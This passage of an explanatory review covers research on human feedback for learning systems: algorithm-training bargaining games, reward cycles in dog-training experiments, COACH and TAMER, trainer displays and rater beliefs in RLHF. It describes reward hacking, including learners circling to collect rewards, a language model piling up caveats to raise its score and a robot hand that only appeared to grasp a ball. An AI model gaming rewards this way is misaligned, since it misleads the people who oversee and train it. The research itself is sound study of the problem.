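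Treiman and colleagues conclude that a disclosure changes behaviour only when people engage with it. But participants in this experiment chose whether to read the disclosure. People who want to know what will happen to their data may also care more about fairness, so the readers might have rejected more offers even without the text. The 2023 experiments avoid this weakness because participants were randomly assigned to receive the notice or not, but their reminder appeared in every round and was hard to miss.

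A second experiment compared a brief disclosure with a detailed one. People spent about the same time reading each, and their behaviour changed by about the same amount. If the detailed text was much longer, the similar reading times suggest that people skimmed it. In that case, the result is weak evidence of how understanding the extra detail affects behaviour, and better evidence of how hard it is to get people to take it in.

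Paid raters have more reason than the participants in these experiments to read what a company gives them, since they can lose the work if they ignore the guidelines. Ordinary chatbot users are more like the participants. A statement in the terms of service that conversations may train future models probably changes the behaviour of only a minority of users, whose conversations then form an unusual part of the training data.

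### One person's share of the data

In the ultimatum experiments, people heard that their choices would train an AI but not how much those choices would count. The economists Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2022) studied this separately in *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Diffused Pivotality*. They used dictator games, in which one player, the dictator, decides how to divide money and the other must accept. Participants first earned the money by completing tasks. The dictator in each pair then made 30 choices between two ways of dividing it. A machine-learning algorithm used these choices to predict what the dictator would do in a 31st round, and its prediction set the real payments for that round. That round accounted for half of the total pay, so people had a strong reason to care what the algorithm learned.

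Everyone in the experiment knew they were training an algorithm. The four groups differed in whose choices the algorithm learned from and whose pay it determined.

| Choices the algorithm learned from | Pay it decided | How dictators behaved |
|---|---|---|
| The dictator's own | The dictator's own pair | Less selfishly |
| The dictator's own | A different pair | Less selfishly |
| The dictator's and one other dictator's | Both pairs | More selfishly |
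| The dictator's and 99 others' | The dictator's own pair | More selfishly |

The second row is there to rule out a financial explanation. Dictators who trained an algorithm for a different pair had no effect on their own final pay, yet they were about as generous as those whose algorithm decided their own pay. This suggests that dictators whose choices were mixed with those of 99 other people did not take more to make up for having little influence on their pay in the final round. Klockmann and colleagues conclude that people became more selfish because they felt less responsible. Sharing the training with just one other person was enough to produce the effect.

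In the version published in the *European Economic Review*, Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval (2025) report that the selfish choices carried over, and spreading responsibility led to algorithms that favoured selfish decisions. The experiment had no group unaware of the training, so it can't show whether people with a 1% share of the data fell back to their ordinary behaviour or became more selfish than usual.

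The obvious temptation for language-model raters is to save effort, for instance by picking the longer answer without checking either, rather than to take a second player's money. They too can excuse themselves by saying that one person's data hardly matters, and this is usually more plausible than in the experiment because large projects collect so many comparisons. Truthfully telling raters how small their part is could therefore make some of them more careless. On a project like WebGPT, where a few contractors did much of the work, telling those contractors how large their part is should make them more careful. Nobody seems to have tested either prediction.

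Dictators who expected other dictators to be selfish were more selfish themselves when they had at least some responsibility for another pair's pay, but not when their choices were mixed in with a hundred people's. Raters who think their colleagues are clicking at random might likewise take less care, though a conscientious rater might instead try to make up for the others.

### Whether it matters who lives with the result

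In the experiments described so far, people behaved much the same whether they or others would face the trained system. *Artificial Intelligence, Ethics, and Intergenerational Responsibility* (Klockmann, von Schenk and Villeval, 2022) suggests that personal risk matters. In its experiment, people's choices in dictator games trained an algorithm that would affect later participants. People who knew this chose equal splits more often, but only if the algorithm might also harm them.

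The results may conflict because people played different roles. A responder who has been offered $2 is already being treated badly and can easily imagine how the next person will feel. A dictator is deciding how much to keep, and may think about the recipient only when they could end up in that position themselves. The experiments also made different comparisons. All the groups in the pivotality experiment knew they were training an algorithm, so it couldn't show whether that knowledge made people more generous.

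Paid raters may never use the model they help to train, or may use it daily without knowing they helped train it. If personal risk affects how people rate, telling raters which product their work will affect could make them more careful.

### From bargaining to comparing answers

These participants were producing behaviour for a machine to learn from. They were therefore more like the contractors who wrote example answers for InstructGPT, or users whose conversations become training data, than like raters comparing two answers that a machine has already produced.

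A notice that choices will train an AI could affect raters less than it affects players in the ultimatum game. It can shift a player from asking "Do I want this $2?" to asking "Should an AI offer people $2?", but a rater who has to say which of two answers is better is already judging what a model should do. On the other hand, a rater who changes a choice to influence the model gives up no money, so even a weak wish to influence it might be enough. A notice could probably shift choices most where a rater's own taste differs from what they think suitable for the public, as with a crude joke that the rater finds funny.

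Players who wanted to teach fairness also had an obvious way to do it, because rejecting $1 out of $10 clearly expresses disapproval of the offer. A rater who wants a model to be more honest has no equally clear way to show it when the more honest answer is also longer, duller and less polite. The bargaining experiments mostly concern whether people want to teach a model something, rather than whether they know which choice teaches it.

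Even in the game, the direction in which players' choices pushed the AI depended on its training objective, which they didn't know. Treiman and colleagues point out that the AI could have been learning to make fair offers, to maximise its own reward or to minimise the players' reward. Suppose that it is learning to maximise its own reward when splitting $10, and that responders always accept $5. If they accept $2 offers 70% of the time, offering $2 earns the AI 0.7 × $8 = $5.60 on average, more than the $5 it would keep from an even split, so it learns to make the low offer. If a notice about training lowers acceptance to 60%, the low offer earns only $4.80 and the AI learns to offer an even split instead, as the players intended.

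Now suppose the AI's goal is to leave the players with as little as possible. A $2 offer gives them $1.40 on average if 70% of such offers are accepted, and $1.20 if 60% are. Each extra rejection makes the low offer better suited to this AI's goal, so the players would be giving up money to make the AI worse. A player who knew only that training was happening couldn't tell which goal the AI had. Anthropic's raters were in a similar position when they had to choose the more harmful of two replies, because the effect of their choice depended on how the developer used it.

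### Worse data, or better

Treiman and colleagues describe the changed behaviour as a problem for algorithms meant to learn unbiased representations of human preferences. This is right if the developer wants to predict ordinary behaviour. A program that advises sellers on how low an offer buyers will accept should be trained on data from people who are deciding for themselves, because data from people trying to set an example would make it predict too many refusals.

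A chatbot developer usually wants to know how the system ought to behave. For that purpose, the choices of people who know they are training it could be a better record than the choices of people who don't. Coyne's distinction between reporting and deciding applies here, because the notice tells people they have a say in what the AI will do. The players were willing to pay for fairer offers to strangers, even if only a few cents, which is some evidence that their choices were sincere.

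Other results count against this reading. People kept rejecting low offers after they had learned that no AI would learn from them, so those choices can't have been instructions to a machine. They also rejected low offers when doing so would teach an AI responder to refuse their own proposals. Dictators trained a more selfish algorithm when one other person shared the responsibility, though it is hard to see why a second trainer should change anyone's view of how an algorithm ought to divide money. The choices seem to reflect partly what people want from an AI, and partly habit, dislike of low offers and a sense of responsibility that varies with how the training is set up.

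None of the three measures of rating quality settles whether people gave better feedback when they knew they were training an AI. Agreement with experts can't be measured, because there is no expert answer to whether a person should accept $3. The fit to a preference model is more informative. In 2023, Treiman and colleagues analysed acceptance with a logistic model, which uses the same sigmoid curve as the Bradley-Terry formula, and found that the training groups' choices depended more strongly on the size of the offer. An algorithm that inferred rewards from those choices would find larger differences between good and bad offers, but those differences wouldn't necessarily be more accurate.

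The most useful test would be to compare how the trained models behave, and it would be cheap to run. Researchers could train one AI on the control group's choices and another on the training group's, show new participants the offers each one makes, and ask which AI they would rather have make offers to other people. If they preferred the one trained on the training group's choices, then telling people they were training an AI would have improved the data for that purpose, even if it made the data a worse record of ordinary bargaining.

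## People training simple agents with reward and punishment

The bargaining experiments tested whether people will pay to teach a machine something, but not what they think a reward does to it. Researchers in robotics and psychology have studied this second question by asking people to train a simple learning program, usually drawn on the screen as a robot or a dog, with rewards and punishments. In most of these studies, each person trains one learner and can watch it respond within seconds.

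Many of the programs use reinforcement learning, the general method that includes RLHF. The program tries actions, receives a numerical reward after each one, and adjusts its behaviour to maximise its total reward over time. The reward normally comes from a rule that a programmer wrote, such as the score in a game. When a person supplies the reward instead, the method works as intended only if people use rewards the way the algorithm assumes.

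### Rewards for actions still to come

Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, tested this assumption with Sophie's Kitchen, a game in which people rewarded a simulated robot in real time. MacQuarrie (2012), summarising a longer 2008 article by Thomaz and Breazeal, reports that 17 of 18 participants succeeded in teaching the robot. However, people didn't use rewards the way the algorithm was designed for.

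A standard reinforcement learner credits a reward to what it has already done. The trainers also used rewards as guidance, to encourage something the robot seemed about to do. Suppose the robot has just put down a spoon and is turning towards a bowl, and the trainer rewards it to encourage it to pick up the bowl. The algorithm instead raises the value of putting down the spoon. MIT Media Lab's project page, *Sophie's Kitchen*, also reports that people gave more positive than negative feedback overall, and that they changed how they rewarded the robot as they refined their mental models of it.

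Thomaz and Breazeal then let people training the robot recommend actions separately, so trainers no longer had to use rewards for both evaluation and guidance, and the robot learned better. They also made the robot look towards what it might do next, which showed trainers its plans and uncertainty. According to *Using informative behavior to increase engagement while learning from human reward* (Li, Whiteson and colleagues, 2015), the gaze led trainers to give fewer unnecessary hints but didn't further improve the robot's learning. Giving fewer hints saves effort, which matters to a company that pays for each rating.

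People who rate language models usually see a finished answer, so they have no next action to encourage, but they can still reward a promising attempt. A rater might prefer a proof that starts well and goes wrong halfway to an answer that doesn't attempt the problem, hoping the model will learn to finish such proofs. Training on that choice makes the whole proof more likely, including the mistake, unless other ratings count against the mistake.

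### Praise that leads in circles

A dog given a biscuit may repeat what it did to get another, or it may take the biscuit as a sign that it did what its owner wanted. In *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019) tested which kind of learner people seem to have in mind when they teach.

They wrote down a model of each. A reward-maximising learner values an action by the reward it brings now and the rewards it makes possible later:

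value of an action = reward now + γ × value of the best action available next

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much later rewards count. A learner that reads rewards as comments instead works out which behaviour the teacher probably has in mind:

P(target behaviour | feedback) ∝ P(feedback | target behaviour) × P(target behaviour)

Such a learner might start with a 50% probability that the correct move is up and 50% that it is right, and be built on the assumption that people praise a correct move 90% of the time and a wrong one 10% of the time. After one praised step up, its probability that up is correct rises to 90%, and after a second to about 99%, so a third reward would barely change it.

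For many simple tasks, the same feedback teaches both learners. To separate them, Ho and colleagues used a grid of nine tiles. The dog starts at the bottom left and should reach a house at the top right by going up twice and right twice. The other four tiles are a garden, which it must avoid. Now take a teacher who gives one point for every correct move and takes one away for every wrong one. The dog can do this:

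| Move | Teacher's judgement | Reward | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up | Correct | +1 | 1 |
| Up | Correct | +1 | 2 |
| Right | Correct | +1 | 3 |
| Down, into the garden | Wrong | −1 | 2 |
| Down, still in the garden | Wrong | −1 | 1 |
| Left, out of the garden and back to the start | Correct | +1 | 2 |

After one loop, the dog is back where it began with two more points. Walking straight home earns four points, and then the rewards stop. If the dog has ten moves, it does better to circle once and then walk home, for six points. With no limit, it can circle forever. Even if each move of delay cuts a reward's value by 10%, endless circling is worth about 4.1 points at the start, against 3.4 for walking home. Computer scientists call such a loop a positive reward cycle. Every reward in the table is an accurate comment on the move before it, so a learner that reads rewards as comments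 is not misled. A teacher who expects the dog to maximise reward has to break the cycle, for instance by rewarding it only when it enters the house or by punishing the garden moves more severely.

Most people's rewards contained such cycles. In the first experiment, 39 workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, watched 24 dogs take one step each. Together, the steps covered every possible move. The workers responded to each step on a scale from a mild shock, through scolding and praise, to a few treats. Ho and colleagues also asked which mixtures of reward and punishment a dog would prefer to nothing. Based on these answers and the rewards, 36 of the 39 workers had created at least one cycle that a dog would want to repeat. With each response scored from −1 to 1, the loop in the table earned an average total of 1.20.

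Fifteen participants rewarded correct moves and punished wrong ones, much like the teacher in the table. Another 16 rewarded almost any step onto the path, even a step backwards, so a dog could earn a point per move by cycling between two tiles. When Ho and colleagues repeated the experiment, 36 of 40 people created cycles using only physical rewards and punishments, and 35 of 40 did so using only verbal ones, so the cycles weren't explained by participants seeing treats as payment and praise as comment.

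Training a dog on single steps is unusual, and a teacher who follows one dog might reward early steps generously and stop once the dog has learned them. So Ho and colleagues had people train one dog, scripted to improve. People lowered their rewards, but not to zero. When the dog finally walked the six-step loop, it still earned 0.67 on average. In a longer version, where the loop came after seven perfect days, the average fell to 0.19, which could have been chance, but people still rewarded the correct steps within the loop.

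The researchers had scripted the dog, so nothing these people did affected it, but they didn't notice. None of the 37 participants in the shorter version gave the dog the lowest rating for responsiveness, and all of them rated their own training above the middle of the scale. They were good at judging the dog's ability, but considerably worse at judging how much it had improved since the day before. Anthropic's raters, who were given a new model each week, could have made the same mistake.

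The last three experiments, with 180 people each, used learners that did respond to feedback. Each person trained one of six learners. Four maximised reward, and two treated rewards as comments on their actions. People taught the whole task to the two that treated rewards as comments. The reward-maximising learners learned to stay on the path, but they often lingered there to collect rewards instead of entering the house. They could have learned the whole task, since in simulations a teacher who rewarded only the final step and punished wrong moves taught all six.

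Participants saw learners exploit their rewards but kept giving rewards anyway. They didn't reduce rewards more for those learners than for others, and in one experiment they gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that were best at planning how to collect them. The overall pattern was the same when a four-year-old boy replaced the dog.

Ho and colleagues conclude that people have a strong bias towards using rewards as communication. It's also possible that people understood that the dog wanted biscuits and saw it pacing, but didn't realise it was pacing to get them. Nobody had told them how the learner worked, and they had only ten short sessions to work it out. Researchers could find out by teaching some participants the algorithm's assumptions and seeing whether they change their rewards. On either explanation, watching the learner go wrong wasn't enough to show people how their rewards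 were affecting it.

People seem to think of punishment in much the same way. In *Punishment*, Sarin, Ho and colleagues found that people expect a punishment that only communicates disapproval to work as well as one that leaves its target worse off. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues (2014) adapted the algorithm to the trainer. Their learners treat feedback as communication and take the trainer's strategy into account, including what the trainer means by giving no feedback.

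RLHF combines both kinds of learning. The reward model treats a rater's choice as evidence of what the rater prefers, which is close to what people seem to intend. But the language model is then trained to maximise the reward model's score. Since it typically gets one score for a whole answer, it can't earn points by pacing back and forth, but it can repeat whatever raters liked. Suppose raters prefer answers with a caveat to answers without one, and the reward model learns to add half a point per caveat. An answer with six caveats gains three points, though no rater wanted six. Raters can correct this only when they see such an answer.

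### Feedback that depends on what the learner already does

*Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues, 2017) showed that people reward the same action in the same situation differently depending on how good the learner has become. Standard reinforcement learning assumes that the reward stays the same.

They also used a virtual dog, which had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told participants that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed them what each meant. The bad dog walked straight across the green tiles, the alright dog took a safe detour, and the good dog took the shortest safe route. Each dog behaved as described for two rounds, but in the third they all took the alright dog's detour. The researchers compared people's responses to the first step of that detour, on a scale from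 −50 to 50.

| What the dog had done before | Average response | Median response |
|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green tiles | +9.8 | +24 |
| Taken the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Taken the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People tended to reward the step when it was an improvement and punish it otherwise. MacGlashan and colleagues don't say how many people took part, but the first row differs from each of the others by a statistically clear margin, while the second and third rows don't clearly differ from each other.

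They propose that human feedback resembles a quantity called the advantage, which measures how much better an action is than what the learner usually does:

advantage = value of the action − average value of the learner's current behaviour

Suppose crossing the green tiles is worth 0, the detour 5 and the shortest route 10. The detour has an advantage of 5 − 0 = 5 for a dog that almost always crosses the green tiles, so it deserves praise, but an advantage of 5 − 10 = −5 for a dog that almost always takes the shortest route. The shortest route itself has an advantage of 10 for the first dog and nearly 0 for the second, so a trainer can stop praising a habit once the dog has it. MacGlashan and colleagues point out that this makes training less work and lets a trainer reward a mediocre action as a step towards a good one.

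The experiment supports the general idea better than the exact formula. People punished a dog that always took the detour, on average at least as much as they punished the good dog. Under the formula, their response should have been near zero, because the dog had done no better or worse than usual. Ho and colleagues' participants departed from the formula in the other direction, by continuing to reward steps that the dog had performed perfectly for days. People seem to judge a learner against its past behaviour, but they also judge it against the behaviour they want.

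MacGlashan and colleagues built an algorithm, COACH, on the assumption that feedback is an advantage. After each response, it changes the learner's weights like this:

change in weights = learning rate × feedback × gradient of log P(action)

Because the gradient points in the direction that makes the action more likely, any praise makes the action more likely, any punishment makes it less likely, and silence changes nothing. A learner in TAMER, an older framework, instead predicts how much feedback each action would get and chooses the action with the highest prediction, without considering later rewards.

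The difference matters when a trainer starts giving less reward. MacGlashan and colleagues used TAMER to train a small wheeled robot to stay still when it saw a ball, giving it many rewards in quick succession, and to drive forward when it saw a cylinder. When they showed it both, it correctly stayed still, but after they rewarded it once for this, it drove forward. Suppose the earlier rewards had led it to predict a reward of 5 for staying and 3 for driving. A single reward of 1 would lower the prediction for staying, and once that fell below 3, the robot would drive. With COACH, the same reward would have strengthened the right behaviour.

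COACH taught the robot five behaviours in less than two minutes each, but one of the authors did the training, so this is weak evidence about ordinary users. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019) adapts COACH to the video game Minecraft, where the learner's only input is raw pixels. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) found that COACH can perform sub-optimally under three kinds of feedback, including advantage feedback, and proved that a modified version converges for all three.

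Comparisons between two answers avoid much of this problem. Suppose a rater judges every answer against v, the quality they have come to expect from the model. When they compare answers A and B, that standard cancels out:

(A − v) − (B − v) = A − B

If raters behave like this, a comparison that Meta collected in the first week of the Llama 2 project could still be useful in the fourteenth, even though raters expected more by then, because each rater applies the same standard to both answers. A thumbs-up on a single answer depends on the rater's standard, so a user who is used to a worse model might approve of an answer that disappoints someone used to a better one.

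The standard doesn't cancel out if the rater is trying to correct the model. A rater who thinks the model has become too wordy might choose a short answer they like less, to push it back. Whether that helps depends on whether the model is too wordy, and the rater has seen only a small sample. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge the same difficulty for their trainers. To give exact advantage feedback, a trainer would need to look inside the learner to see how likely it is to take each action, so in practice trainers estimate this from what they observe. For a virtual dog on a small grid, they can do so after a few rounds. For a language model, an interface could show the rater ten more answers to the same prompt, which would help them judge whether what they saw in the first answer is typical.

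### A display of uncertainty and a display of performance

*Using Informative Behavior to Increase Engagement in the TAMER Framework* (Li, Hung and colleagues, 2013) is the closest controlled test of giving trainers more information. Participants trained a TAMER learner to play Tetris, in which falling pieces pile up and the player clears lines by filling them. They pressed one key to approve of where the learner had put a piece and another to disapprove. They could train as often as they liked for seven days.

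The researchers recruited 70 people from more than ten countries and assigned them at random to three groups. They dropped 19 who never started or who returned with the wrong ID, which left 51. The control group saw only the game. The second group also saw a bar chart of the learner's uncertainty about each placement, and the third also saw a bar chart of the lines the learner had cleared in each game. The learner was the same for everyone and had no access to either chart, so the charts could affect it only through the trainers.

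| Display | Trainers | Moves trained, against control | Feedback given, against control | Lines cleared per game after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 16 | | | 926.5 |
| Uncertainty | 19 | 274% more | 390% more | 645.1 |
| Performance | 16 | 565% more | 165% more | 1,241.8 |

Both displays led people to give significantly more feedback, but the differences in lines cleared were not statistically significant (one-sided p = 0.24 for the uncertainty group and 0.267 for the performance group). Chance could easily have produced gaps of this size. Nearly five times as much feedback therefore brought no detectable improvement. In their abstract, Li and colleagues nevertheless describe the performance display as improving the learner.

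The likely reason is how the chart measured uncertainty. Uncertainty was higher the less the current position resembled those on which the trainer had already given feedback. It was the sum of the distances to the three most similar of those positions, weighted 0.55, 0.3 and 0.15 from nearest to farthest. If the distances are 10, 20 and 40, the uncertainty is 5.5 + 6 + 6 = 17.5. Once the trainer responds to the current position, the three distances become 0, 10 and 20, and the uncertainty drops to 0 + 3 + 3 = 6. The drop is the same whether the trainer approved or disapproved, and whether or not they were right.

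A trainer who wanted to shrink the bars could therefore press either key. The researchers think some did this, and cite the management saying "you get what you measure". Trainers in the uncertainty group gave feedback on a wider range of positions, including stacks piled high in the middle, from which the learner probably had little to gain. Within that group, trainers with more focused feedback ended up with better learners, but this is a correlation, and these trainers may simply have been better at Tetris.

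The performance chart seems to have encouraged people to watch more than to intervene. Based on group averages, trainers who saw the chart gave about 40% as much feedback per move as the control group, while the uncertainty group gave about 130% as much. The chart group's longer training doesn't necessarily show greater interest, because a learner that plays well survives longer and makes more moves per game. But they also trained for more than three times as many hours, which is harder to explain by longer games if they could speed up the game.

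The 2015 article by Li and colleagues analyses the same 51 people, so it isn't a replication. It adds a simulation showing that trainers distracted by the uncertainty chart could have caused the worse results by giving poor feedback just to lower the bars. The simulation can't show that real trainers did this. In a later project, the group told trainers how their learner ranked against other people's. Li, Dibeklioğlu and colleagues report in *Towards Learning from Implicit Human Reward* that such competition can greatly affect trainers' engagement.

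Li and colleagues describe an earlier experiment by Knox and colleagues in which the learner was programmed to make worse moves whenever the trainer's feedback became sparse. This also led trainers to give feedback more often, but the learners performed worse than ones that always made their best move.

### When the rater sees no response

Tetris trainers could see their learner change during a single game, but a paid rater may wait a week for a new model or never see one. Dozens of other people have also helped to shape that model. Ho and colleagues' participants couldn't work out what their rewards were doing even when they had a learner to themselves, so it would be surprising if language-model raters could learn from experience what their ratings do.

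A performance chart would help raters less than it helps a Tetris trainer. Suppose 50 raters contribute equally in a week, and the new model wins 55% of comparisons against the old one, where an unchanged model would win 50%. Each rater's share of the improvement is about 0.1 percentage points. A win rate measured on 1,000 prompts has a standard error of about 1.6 points, so raters couldn't see their own contribution in the chart, let alone the effect of one choice. The chart might still motivate them, but the Tetris trainers were volunteers who decided how long to train. A rater with fixed hours can't train six times as long, so a chart could at most change how carefully they work.

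An uncertainty display would be easier to build, because a developer can estimate the reward model's uncertainty about a pair of answers without retraining anything. The display could direct raters to the pairs where a judgement is most useful. But if the developer rewards raters for reducing the uncertainty, the display will have the same problem as the Tetris chart, because careless choices can reduce uncertainty too. It would be safer to use uncertainty to decide which pairs to show, hide the number from raters, and judge their work by whether their choices are right.

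## What raters believe the trained model will be able to do

Whether a rater should reward a promising but flawed proof can depend on what the model will be able to do after training, and the rater can only guess at that.

MacGlashan and colleagues showed that people judge a step partly by how good the learner has been so far. In *A Descriptive and Normative Theory of Human Beliefs in RLHF*, Dandekar, Deshmukh and colleagues (2025) study what happens when people judge a step by how good they think the learner will become. They use a formula, a simulation and an experiment on people that used videos of a self-driving car instead of text.

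### The cliff road

A rater might compare two clips of a car on its way to the same place, one on a short road along the edge of a cliff and the other on a longer road well away from it. The car drives perfectly in both. If the rater expects the trained car to drive just as well, they should prefer the cliff road. But if the trained car takes that road and drives slightly worse than in the clip, it may go over the edge, either on the stretch shown or further on, so it would have been better to teach it to take the long road.

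A rater's estimate of the risk of falling can change which road they prefer. Suppose a safe trip on the cliff road earns 1 point for the time saved, a fall loses 20 points, and the long road scores 0. A rater who thinks the car will fall 1% of the time values the cliff road at 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 20 = 0.79. A rater who thinks it will fall 10% of the time values it at 0.9 − 2 = −1.1. The two roads are equally good when the risk is just under 5%.

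The belief-based preference model of Dandekar and colleagues puts such values into the usual sigmoid:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(α × (advantage of A − advantage of B))

The advantage of a clip is the sum of the advantages of its actions, with later ones discounted. As with MacGlashan's dogs, an advantage compares an action with what the learner would usually do, but here the learner is the car the rater imagines after training. Earlier models either count only the rewards within the clip or assume the car will act perfectly afterwards. The parameter α sets how reliably people choose the option they value more. With α = 1, the first rater chooses the cliff road 69% of the time and the second 25%. An algorithm that ignored the raters' beliefs would infer that they care differently about time or safety, when they only disagree about the car's skill.

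### What a wrong belief can cost

Dandekar and colleagues define an ideal belief so that they can measure the harm done by a wrong one. They take a fixed set of pairs and consider every possible way of rating them. Each way leads to a trained agent, and one of these agents performs best. The ideal belief is one that would lead a rater to give the ratings that produce this agent. It is a belief in a perfect agent only in special cases, such as when there are unlimited error-free ratings and the agent can learn any behaviour. The researchers use the ideal belief only as a reference point and don't expect anyone to calculate it in practice.

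They then prove a limit on the damage:

return with the mistaken belief ≥ best achievable return − δ / (1 − γ)

Here the disagreement δ is the distance between the rater's estimate of an action's value and the ideal estimate, and γ is the discount on later rewards. If the real risk on the cliff road is 10% and the rater believes it is 1%, δ is 0.79 − (−1.1) = 1.89. With γ = 0.9, the loss is at most 18.9 points. This limit allows for the worst case, in which the car keeps arriving at the same fork. A tighter version weights each mistake by how often the trained agent reaches the situation where it occurs. If the car meets the fork once, at the start, the limit falls to 1.89. The actual loss is 1.1, the difference in value between the cliff road and the long road.

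The proof assumes single-step clips, raters who never choose the option they think worse, and an agent that obeys every rating. It also assumes a tabular policy, which stores a separate decision for each situation, so a mistaken rating in one situation doesn't affect the others. A language model uses the same weights in every situation. Dandekar and colleagues extend the bound to noisy ratings but leave shared weights to future work, so the bound does not quantify the harm from a wrong belief when the learner is a language model.

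They studied a less restricted agent in simulation. It had to cross a grid of 49 squares to reach a goal worth 200 points. Two cliff squares, each with a 200-point penalty, lay directly between the start and the goal. The noise level is the probability that the agent moved at random instead of as intended. Simulated raters judged random walks on the grid while assuming a noise level, which could be wrong. The table gives the average return after training.

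| Noise the rater expected | Actual noise 0 | Actual noise 0.1 | Actual noise 0.3 | Actual noise 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7.92 | 3.11 | −4.07 | −8.45 |
| 0.1 | 3.49 | 1.47 | −4.92 | −10.91 |
| 0.3 | 1.71 | −0.88 | −3.70 | −8.18 |
| 0.5 | 3.47 | −0.32 | −4.14 | −7.36 |

Raters with the correct belief got the best result in three of the four columns, although at noise 0.3 the 95% intervals of the top two results overlap slightly. In the fourth column, noise 0.1, raters who expected a perfect agent did clearly better than those with the correct belief (3.11 versus 1.47).

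The researchers had expected returns to fall as raters' beliefs moved further from the truth, but the table supports this only loosely. Raters who expected noise of 0.1 did worse in every column than raters who expected none, even when the actual noise was 0.5 and 0.1 was the closer guess. Something besides the mismatch must be affecting the results, possibly the training algorithm, which belongs to a family that assumes raters have a perfect agent in mind.

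Expecting perfection from the two noisiest agents lowered the score by 0.37 and 1.09 points compared with the correct belief, while doubting a perfect agent lowered it by between 4.4 and 6.2. A rater who knew only that the four noise levels were equally likely would do best on average by assuming a perfect agent. The simulation therefore gives little support to a general rule that raters should expect less of the agent, though it used one small map, and a map with more cliffs might reverse the conclusion.

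A developer could also design the algorithm to account for raters' beliefs instead of trying to change them. Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, score a clip by the rewards in it plus the rater's own estimate of what will follow, and have the algorithm learn both. In their example, a rater wants a robot to reach a treasure quickly and prefers a step to the left, wrongly believing that a robot leaving the grid on the left will reappear on the right, near the treasure. An algorithm that treats this belief as correct infers that the left edge is valuable in itself. If the algorithm also learns the rater's estimate, it can attribute the choice to a mistaken expectation and still learn that the rater wants the treasure. The proof assumes that all the choices follow from one consistent picture of the future, which is hard for one rater to satisfy and harder for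 the dozens a company uses.

### A crash video and a safe one

In the driving study, Dandekar and colleagues asked people to compare 15 pairs of clips from a driving simulator and told them that their preferences would help improve a self-driving car. Both clips in a pair showed legal driving on the same route for the same length of time, but in one the car drove faster and left less room for error. In one pair, for instance, the car overtook a slow vehicle in one clip and stayed behind it in the other. Participants marked which clip they preferred, why they preferred it, and how confident they were.

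The researchers had first divided them at random into three groups. One group watched a video of the car obeying the rules and overtaking safely, another watched a video of it drifting across lanes and crashing into obstacles, and the control group saw no video. Both video groups also wrote down which skills the car should learn.

The researchers kept 146 of the 259 participants, excluding anyone who did not strongly prefer, with extreme confidence, normal driving to both crashing and running a red light. They then removed eight more people at random, which left 46 in each group, and averaged each person's answers, counting only the extremely confident ones.

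People who had seen the crash leaned more towards the cautious clips than people who had seen the safe drive (p = 0.015). Cliff's delta was 0.31, which the researchers call a small effect. It means that if each person in one group is paired with each person in the other, the share of pairs in which the person who saw the crash was more cautious is 31 percentage points higher than the share in which they were less cautious. Neither group differed significantly from the control group (p = 0.229 for the crash video and 0.847 for the safe one), so it isn't clear whether the crash made people more cautious, the safe drive made them less cautious, or both.

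The filtering makes me-too small samples of what began as a reasonably large study, and it also creates a possible bias.

The researchers removed 44% of the participants after assigning them to groups, and then removed many of the remaining answers. Dandekar and colleagues argue that unsure answers on online platforms often come from people who are rushing, which is plausible when each question requires watching two videos. But the videos may also have changed how sure people felt. If the crash made cautious people more certain and bold people more hesitant, counting only the certain answers would make the group that saw it look more cautious even if nobody's preference had changed. Running the same test on all the answers would show how much this matters.

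Watching a crash may also remind people that roads are dangerous, whatever they think of this car. The researchers had GPT-4 score the written comments on the car's skills for safety, and the crash group's comments scored lower. That suggests the video lowered people's opinion of the car, but they had just watched it crash and may have been judging its current driving rather than predicting how it would drive after training. Adding a group that watched a human driver crash would help separate fear of the road from doubts about the car.

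The study supports the claim that one short video can shift ratings. It doesn't show whether the shift improved the ratings, because the researchers didn't train a car on the answers. The two videos can't both have been typical of the same car, so at least one group probably based its ratings on a false impression.

### Finished answers and unfinished tasks

When raters compare ordinary chatbot answers, the belief-based formula has a surprising consequence, which is that the belief drops out. If each step has a predictable result, and leaving discounting aside, the advantages in a clip add up to:

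total advantage = rewards in the clip + value of where it ends − value of where it starts

Both values depend on what the rater thinks the model will do next. When a rater compares two answers to the same prompt, the last term is the same for both and cancels. If the answers also end the exchange, the middle term is zero because nothing follows them. The choice should then depend only on the quality of the text, not on how capable the rater thinks the model is.

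Raters' beliefs about what the trained model will be able to do also matter when the rated text is one step in a longer task. Suppose a rater is comparing two first steps by a coding agent: rewriting a database directly, or making a backup first. Rewriting it directly saves time if the agent will get the rest right, but otherwise the backup is worth having. This is another form of the overtaking problem. Anthropic's raters faced a milder version, since the conversation continued from whichever reply they chose.

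Raters who consider what habit a finished answer would teach may also consider the trained model's ability. For example, one answer to a question about a drug dose might state the dose correctly, while another refers the user to a pharmacist. The first answer is more useful in itself. But the rater might expect the trained model to get such doses right only 70% of the time, and think a wrong dose does four times as much harm as a right one does good. The habit of stating doses would then have an expected value of 0.7 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5, so the referral would look better.

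Whether this rater's caution helps depends on the reward model. If it can distinguish right doses from wrong ones, the rater should choose the correct answer, because choosing the referral would train the reward model to score correct answers lower. Other comparisons will penalise wrong doses, so the language model can learn to state a dose only where it tends to be right. If the reward model can't make that distinction, it may reward any dose stated with confidence, and the rater's caution does some good. Raters can't find out which is true, but the developer can test it.

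### How well people judge language models

A rater can be wrong even about what the model has just done. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, recall a simulated robot hand that evaluators praised for grasping a ball when it was only in front of the ball. They propose that an algorithm should estimate what the evaluators believed they saw and treat the praise as feedback on that, so that the praise encourages grasping. Their paper is theoretical, and they have yet to try this on real raters.

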